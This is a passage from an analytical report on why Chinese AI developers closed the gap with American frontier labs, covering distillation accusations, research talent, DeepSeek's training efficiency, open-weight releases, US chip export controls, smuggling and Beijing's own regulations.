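Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training, so they evidently have a lot to work out for themselves. American companies can also copy Chinese ones, especially those that publish their methods.

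The low cost of imitation also doesn't explain why China in particular caught up. Developers in Europe, Japan and India can read the same papers, but their models have not come as close to the frontier.

### The accusations of distillation

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its small Gemini Flash models from larger ones. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models to train competing ones.

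Soon after R1 came out in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of breaking this rule. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

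The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The totals below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). They cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives the daily average.

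| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The US government made the same accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House warning from April. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander". In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since 2024 and the Chinese government probably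 knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy.

OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on September 30 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, OpenAI's president had declined to confirm that Moonshot had distilled American models (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

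Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Better evidence that the practice is widespread comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and its *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that they show increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs.

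China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations over Kimi K3. It said there was no evidence and accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). After the September accusations, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times.

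The ministry is right that American companies do this too. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Moonshot publishes Kimi for others to build on, while Anthropic prohibits any use of Claude in China.

### How much can a model learn from another?

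Distillation can produce very large gains on easy tasks. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small model with three billion parameters on worked solutions from American frontier developers' models. Its score on school-level word problems rose from 1% to between 52% and 55%. On harder competition problems it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and final answers alone.

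*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that the benefit was also smaller for larger students. Training students to match a teacher's choice of words added 4.3 percentage points on olympiad mathematics for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but nothing for models with four or eight billion. All these students were much smaller than Kimi K3, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a larger student can absorb. It used R1 to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

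| Model | Mathematics competition (AIME) | Advanced science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this kind of evidence that distillation lets a company reach broad, near-frontier ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, a tenfold compute disadvantage shrinks to 3.3-fold. Compute needs also usually fall threefold each year, so the follower could match the leader's model after 13 months instead of 25. That lag would still be longer than the one analysts measured in 2026.

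Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, assessed the February distillation accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but thought those of Moonshot and MiniMax might amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully.

The later figures weaken the first of those judgements, because DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July were about 80 times the earlier count. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. But the American agencies mentioned only billions of tokens, so the exchanges may have been much shorter.

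The main limit on distillation, which more data does not remove, is that reinforcement learning depends on the model's own attempts rather than a teacher's. Developers use a stronger model's answers mostly before that stage, to give their own model its first reasoning habits. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that distillation matters less as companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. It also argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3's training, though older Claude models were available.

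Several other analysts think distillation is a secondary cause. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow so quickly. Beren (2026) thinks in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that losing access to distillation would not hold Chinese companies back much. According to Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, the loss would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies that have less data of their own than ByteDance or Xiaomi.

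In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). This may test the "critical core" description. If that description is right, Chinese models should fall behind in 2027, unless their developers find another model to distill. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon after the change to be evidence either way.

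Distillation may even have made it easier to comply with Chinese regulation. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Such examples would help a company train its model to answer those questions.

### Where the researchers are

China had the people to use what others discovered. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, tracked who wrote the best papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The table combines its results for 2019 and 2022 with a Carnegie Endowment sample of 2025 NeurIPS authors, reported by EconoTimes. The Carnegie sample may not be directly comparable with MacroPolo's results.

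| Year | First degree from China | Working in China | Working in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | – | 41% | 34% |

China has long educated many of the world's AI researchers, but more of them now work in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how the state created this supply of researchers through AI degrees, extra funding for technical subjects and AI lessons in schools.

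Talent best explains why China caught up and other followers did not. It explains the timing less well, because the research workforce grows gradually, while the lag fell sharply in the eight months before R1.

Conference papers are also an imperfect measure of the ability to build frontier models. American companies still attract many of the strongest researchers, including Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

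### How DeepSeek trained V3 for $5.6 million

DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, used three main methods to save compute and memory.

The first is a *mixture of experts*. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in small networks known as experts. In most layers of the model, a routing component chooses eight of 256 experts for each token, alongside one that is always active. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion parameters at a time. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens:

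6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as many calculations. The real saving is smaller, because a model that did so would probably also have performed better.

V3 also compresses its *attention memory*, the record a model keeps of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again as it writes. In a long text, this record can fill a chip's memory. In DeepSeek's previous model, V2, the record was 93% smaller than in the company's older 67-billion-parameter model. Compression helps most when people use the model, but it also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model has to write a huge number of practice answers.

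The third method is *low-precision training*. DeepSeek trained V3 using 8-bit numbers for most multiplications, instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take up half the memory, and a chip can process up to twice as many per second, but they are less exact, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In its trials, the error that training tries to minimise stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit numbers.

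DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute used for Meta's Llama 3, the next best open model, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours of training and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million.

That figure became famous as the cost of catching up with OpenAI, but it covers only V3's final training. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. If final training accounted for a quarter of DeepSeek's compute, for example, the total would be about $22 million before salaries. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which also excludes the research behind it.

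DeepSeek's efficiency was also less exceptional than its reputation suggests. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft got 60 times as much. Microsoft's advantage comes partly from its focus on small models, which it trained on data generated by OpenAI's models, so this measure of efficiency includes the benefits of distillation.

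Efficiency gains narrow the gap only if Chinese developers make them faster than the leaders do. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could adopt them at once. Chinese developers therefore have to keep finding new gains, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Moonshot said it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. China's AI regulations don't restrict this kind of engineering.

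### Why give the models away?

Publishing weights attracts users who might not trust or pay for a Chinese online service, and outsiders then help test and improve the models, as the technology specialist Alvin Graylin said in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). The programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler work.

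Low prices also help Chinese firms catch up. In a July 2026 comparison by Fortune, a million output tokens cost $15 on Kimi K3, $4.40 on GLM-5.2 and $0.87 on DeepSeek V4, compared with $50 on Anthropic's Fable.

Openness also helps companies recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that publishing research gives a company a cultural appeal that attracts talented people. Engineers can show the world what they have built, which partly makes up for lower pay.

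Most foreign users discovered DeepSeek because of R1, so they cannot explain the breakthrough of January 2025. Chinese companies learned from one another's published models, which more convincingly explains what came next. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 largely on DeepSeek V3, which spared it much of the work of developing a new one. Before that, Chinese developers learned from Meta's open models. For example, the start-up 01.AI used Llama's design for its first model in 2023.

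Publishing models makes it harder to earn money from them, because anyone can offer a downloaded model more cheaply than the company that paid to train it. Moonshot had annual revenue of just over $200 million when investors valued it at more than $20 billion in May 2026, so it depends on their willingness to wait for returns. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed.

### Money, electricity and the state

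Funding explains how Chinese companies could afford to compete with their American rivals, but they had less of it, and this was one of the disadvantages they had to overcome. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 from backers that included Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek relied on profits from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, to build V3 and R1.

China has an advantage in electricity. It has twice the generating capacity of the United States, as Yu notes, and since 2022 it has been building data centres in western provinces where land and power are cheap. But power did not limit DeepSeek in 2024. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, training V3 used about 3.9 million kilowatt-hours. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost around $300,000, or 6% of the reported training cost. Cheap electricity will matter more as data centres grow, provided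 China has enough chips to put in them.

Yu sums up the state's role with the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Local governments compete for AI companies, and procurement rules guarantee customers for Chinese chips. Government venture funds also invested about $184 billion in more than 9,600 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman.

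The best evidence that state support leads to innovation comes from facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared companies that won contracts with Chinese police forces. Some forces had many surveillance cameras and could give a company a lot of video to train on, while others had few. Companies with the data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. Both groups had the money and prestige of a police contract, so the data probably explains the difference.

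This finding is hard to extend to chatbots. Language models learn mostly from text and code, so street video would not help them much. SenseTime, one of the best-known facial recognition companies, is not among China's leading developers of language models. DeepSeek, which led the catch-up, was not a police contractor. State support for universities, electricity and the wider technology industry probably mattered more than police contracts.

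### A home market without ChatGPT or Claude

Chinese chatbots do not have to compete openly with ChatGPT or Claude at home, because China's blocking and registration rules keep both out and American companies also stay away by choice. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it cut off direct access for Chinese software developers. Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu responded with free offers to win those customers. Anthropic prohibits the use of its services in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to The Hacker News (2026).

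Regulation may have helped Chinese companies, but how much depends on what would have happened without the Chinese rules. If the American bans had stayed in place anyway, China's market would still have been closed to most people, and the rules added little protection. If American companies stayed away because of the rules, as Anthropic's mention of regulatory risks suggests, the benefit could have been large.

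Protection from American competition does not produce frontier models by itself. Anthropic also treats Russia as an unsupported country, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, yet Russian developers have not come close to the frontier. China had a much larger market, more researchers and dozens of companies competing fiercely with one another. The protection is also incomplete, because many people in China use American models through intermediaries.

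### Which causes need a leader to follow?

Most of these causes would have worked at least as well under lighter rules. The table separates them from the causes that depend on someone else being ahead.

| Cause | As strong under lighter rules? | Needs a leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and known results | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation | Yes | Mostly, since the strongest teachers belong to the leader |
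| Research talent | Yes | No |
| Engineering efficiency | Yes | No |
| Open-weight release | Yes | No |
| Capital, electricity and state support | Yes | No |
| Closed home market | Only if American companies stayed away anyway | Yes, because protection matters most against a stronger foreign product |

Talent best explains why China was able to catch up, while the chance to follow firms that were already ahead best explains how it did so quickly and with so little compute. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, and the two contributions may not be separable, because skilled researchers are better at copying a method and an efficient company gets more out of distilled data.

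Chinese companies have been helped by having American leaders to follow, which the leaders themselves don't have, and they will lose that help as they approach the frontier. If a Chinese company takes the lead while the current rules are still in force, its later progress will be much better evidence about the effect of regulation than the catch-up has been.

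## Which government measures have slowed Chinese AI firms?

American limits on chip sales have probably slowed Chinese developers more than any rule made in Beijing. China's own pressure on companies to use domestic chips has made the chip shortage worse and seems to have delayed at least one DeepSeek model. The Chinese crackdown on internet companies between 2020 and 2022 discouraged investors and founders, but nobody has shown that it led to weaker language models. The controls on exporting AI technology that Beijing proposed in October 2026 have caused no visible delay so far.

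Unlike the content rules, limits on chips and money restrict development itself. A company can meet the content rules while its engineers keep working on the next model. A shortage of chips limits every experiment they run, whether or not the company launches a product, and the company can't fix it by filing paperwork. Scarce investment also limits development because it leaves the company less to spend on chips and researchers.

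### Which chips can Chinese companies buy?

The US government began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the limits repeatedly since. Most of the table's entries on American changes come from ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington requires licences for the strongest AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 |
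| October 2023 | It extends the limits to the H800 and A800, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the first ones |
| April 2025 | It halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, but allows them again three months later |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review applications for the H200 case by case |
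| August 2026 | Beijing lets the first H200s into the country |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres |

The United States still bans exports of the most advanced chips to China, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, and attaches conditions to exports of the H200. Under the January rule, published in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers. The buyer must also prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

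Few chips have arrived by this route. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In its third quarter, Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. By mid-November it was no longer shipping them (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

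At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which is a lot for one start-up but not for a whole country. International Energy Agency figures quoted by ABC News imply that five large technology companies would together invest about $175 billion a quarter in 2026. The $2.4 billion in Chinese purchases is less than 1.5% of that, although the $175 billion also pays for buildings and other equipment.

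### How much does the shortage cost?

According to the Jamestown Foundation, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China was two years behind America because it had only 5% of America's compute. The remarks come from a leaked transcript, described in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026), and accounts of them differ. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives the lag as six to 18 months, but also reports that Liang blamed a lack of compute rather than talent.

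Liang had a reason to emphasise chips, since investors can pay for more of them. But he said much the same in a 2024 interview, when DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. He said that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

Other developers agree. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all. The same month Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that OpenAI could devote enormous compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve existing customers. The shortage therefore affects frontier development directly, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips.

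The share of the shortage due to export controls is harder to estimate. According to the Jamestown Foundation, AI spending in 2025 came to at least $350 billion at the four biggest American technology companies and less than $40 billion at their Chinese counterparts. If Chinese companies spent about a ninth as much and had a twentieth of the compute, lower spending accounts for most of the gap, leaving a factor of about 2.3 for the worse and more expensive chips that the controls force on them. However, the controls probably also explain some of the lower spending, because companies can't buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them.

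Even a factor of 2.3 could matter a great deal. The formula used earlier for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gives these lags for a twentieth, and for the factor of 2.3 alone:

| Yearly reduction in the compute needed | Lag with a twentieth of the leader's compute | Part of the lag due to a factor of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33 months | 9 months |
| 16-fold | 13 months | 4 months |
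| 60-fold | 9 months | 2 months |

The total lags in the middle column are all longer than the two to eight months that analysts measured in 2026, so the formula overstates the delay from having less compute, or Liang's 5% is too low. Copying and distillation also make up for some of the missing chips. Even if the true delay were half of what the last column gives, the controls would still account for one to four or five months of the lag.

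Chinese companies caught up fastest between May 2024 and January 2025, when the export controls were already two years old. This is weaker evidence against the controls' effectiveness than it seems, because DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until stricter limits arrived in October 2023. The effect of those limits should have grown as the old chips aged and American companies bought newer ones.

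The lag grew again during 2025. It shrank in 2026, but in late November *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. The evidence is consistent with controls buying time, but the claim about who leads is a prediction about what Chinese companies will achieve with the chips they can get.

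### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smuggling makes the controls less effective. On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

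The hearing was largely about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion is five times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the third quarter of 2026. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Singapore has investigated whether someone falsely declared where servers were going, and Malaysia is looking into whether chips were re-exported.

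Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer to train a model over the internet. Megaspeed offered this service from data centres in Southeast Asia.

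On November 16, 2026, the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' indirect access to American chips. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that foreign data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify the end users. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models on American chips. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face additional licensing requirements, because officials consider the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

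If rented chips have been important, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. But Anthropic began using new safeguards against distillation only weeks before the rule, so it will be hard to tell which caused any slowdown. Ahmed, in warning of a nine-month lag, already cites both export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

Companies pay smugglers for American chips or rent data centres in other countries, which is evidence that the controls matter. A developer with enough good chips at home would have little reason to do either.

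### Beijing's pressure to use Chinese chips

Beijing, like Washington, has kept Nvidia chips out of China. In July 2025, days after the United States allowed H20 sales again, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a "back door". In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. The United States had approved H200 sales by July 2026, but Beijing let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

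The best-documented setback from this policy is DeepSeek's. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train R2, the successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run on Ascend, even with help from Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. R2's launch, planned for May, had not taken place when the article appeared.

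Training demands more of chips than running a finished model does, because thousands of them have to work together for weeks. Liang told investors that four Huawei chips are needed to match one from Nvidia. If a training run needs 2,000 Nvidia chips and each fails once every 50,000 hours on average, one will fail about every 25 hours, and the engineers may have to restart from the last saved version. A run on 8,000 equally reliable Huawei chips would have a failure about every six hours. The 8,000 chips would also have to exchange more data, and Huawei's software was less mature than Nvidia's.

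DeepSeek's failed training on Huawei chips is the clearest case of Chinese government policy slowing a frontier model, but the evidence has weaknesses. The sources were anonymous, and the Financial Times also reported slow data labelling. The United States halted H20 sales during the same months. DeepSeek updated its older models in the meantime, but V4 Pro came out only in April 2026, 15 months after R1. The failed training may explain a few of those months, but the public evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

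Beijing has since become more flexible, at least towards large companies. James reports that ByteDance and Tencent may each have American permission for up to 100,000 H200s, but most have to stay outside mainland China. A company with data centres abroad can still train on them there, but a start-up without such data centres would have to rent, which the November rule makes harder.

The pressure may eventually help Chinese developers, because it gives domestic chipmakers customers and practice. Liang told investors that Chinese chips had a historic opportunity to replace Nvidia's and that Huawei could make this possible within about a year. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) also reports that he said DeepSeek's compute could support only models with parameters on the order of ten billion, presumably counting those active at one time. For now Huawei can't make enough chips,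 so a company that gives up Nvidia's may have less compute.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The fines on Alibaba, the cancelled Ant Group share sale and the end of much private tutoring were only part of the crackdown on China's internet companies. In July 2021, the CAC opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after Didi sold shares in New York. It soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion. Regulators fined the food delivery company Meituan more than $500 million for abusing its market power. They also limited children to three hours of online games a week and approved no new games for more than eight months.

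The best evidence about new firms comes from *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (2024), by Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu. They studied the antitrust guidelines that China issued for internet platforms in February 2021. The official aim was to protect competition, which should have made room for start-ups. They compared affected industries with others, before and after the guidelines were issued, and found that entrepreneurship fell in the affected ones. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all industries equally, such as the pandemic.

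The Financial Times reported a more dramatic but less reliable figure in 2024. According to its data, from the research company IT Juzi, the number of start-ups founded in China fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The 2018 figure predates the crackdown by two years, so something else may have caused much of the decline. The property slump and falling American investment hurt start-ups too. Databases like IT Juzi's also tend to miss recent companies, because many go unnoticed until they raise money.

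Having fewer start-ups in shopping or food delivery does not necessarily lead to worse language models, and Chinese organisations trained very large models throughout the crackdown. Alibaba announced a version of its M6 model with ten trillion parameters in 2021, the year of its record fine. In August 2022, Tsinghua University and Zhipu released GLM-130B, a model meant to compete with OpenAI's GPT-3. The crackdown may have helped AI developers by pushing engineers and investors out of consumer apps and into fields that the government favoured.

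The crackdown could also have done harm that nobody has measured. Alibaba and Tencent had the money and data centres to invest heavily in language models before ChatGPT, but in those years both were cutting costs and trying to satisfy regulators. China was far behind when ChatGPT appeared, but this is poor evidence that the crackdown did harm, because Google faced no such crackdown and was also unprepared.

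### Sending a model abroad or serving it online

The newest measures concern where Chinese AI technology may go. On October 16, 2026, China proposed controlling exports of 23 AI technologies as part of a wider revision covering 40 technologies. The revision would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

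The proposal would control the deployment of models overseas but exempt access through websites, apps and paid software connections, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). For example, a German company could send questions over the internet to a Chinese model containing restricted technology, because the model would stay on the developer's computers in China. The controls would apply if the developer installed the model on a server in Frankfurt.

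The export controls govern who possesses the technology, regardless of a model's output. They are nearly the reverse of the Interim Measures, which regulate online services in China and largely do not restrict the publication of weights.

Open-weight models are a difficult case because publishing the weights gives everyone a copy. The proposal would make publishing them fairly easy by exempting technology that is already public and simplifying licensing for new open-source releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes these licences as automatic. Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad would also have a simpler procedure.

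Exporters have had to register certain transfers since October 16, although the rules are not final. By October 22, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster had reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them abroad. Registration therefore took the two companies no more than six days. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026).

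Moonshot's release dates do not suggest a delay either. It published the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after launching the model in July, before the registration requirement existed. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the requirement began and published the weights 12 days later.

According to the state broadcaster's account, companies could carry on commercialising their models "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). That account gives the government's view, but a start-up founder interviewed by 财联社 also welcomed the change. The founder said smaller companies had previously had to guess what the law allowed, so they had been cautious about foreign business. A clear rule could burden them less than the uncertainty it replaced.

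Other measures could do more damage, because they affect investors. In April 2026, the government ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. It then tightened control over foreign deals involving Chinese technology. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials also discussed restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Investors fund start-ups partly in the hope that a large company will buy them, so blocking such sales makes it harder for later start-ups to raise money. The leading developers show no sign of this difficulty yet. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, after the Manus order.

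### Will Beijing stop open releases?

At the same meetings, in the summer of 2026, the Commerce Ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Moonshot still published Kimi K3 a few weeks later. Webster concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that officials could have stopped such releases but did not consider the risk unacceptable.

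Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, says open models attract users, investors and staff, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and suit developers that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. The Jamestown Foundation adds that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model whose weights they can inspect.

Webster then gives four reasons why the risks had not outweighed these benefits by August 2026:

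- Officials are confident that they control the Chinese internet. A dissident with an uncensored model would still have to reach people through closely monitored platforms, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware.
- China was already vulnerable to hackers. A new model is dangerous only in the hands of someone with the skill, computing power and motive to use it, and the United States, the most capable adversary, has stronger models of its own.
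- Officials have other ways to reduce the risk of biological or chemical weapons. For example, developers could leave dangerous information out of the training data or train a model to refuse such requests.
- China is following the United States. American developers will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block a release at home.

The last reason weakens as the lag shrinks. With a six-month lag, officials have six months to watch what happens with an American model before a Chinese company matches it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind when Moonshot published its weights.

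Webster thinks a serious incident, or a demonstration that a model can help make a new pathogen, could change Beijing's mind. An open model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos could also do so. In July, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego similarly said in Shen (2026) that China might come to see such models as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

That possibility has already partly come true. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in some British tests, and Beijing did not stop Moonshot from publishing it. Moonshot removed hacking data, which is the kind of targeted precaution that Webster expected officials might accept instead of a ban.

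In July 2026, Xi Jinping publicly called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that the official phrase for "open source" is so vague that the government could ban open-weight models and still use it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) says that government support played a substantial role in the success of open models but might not last.

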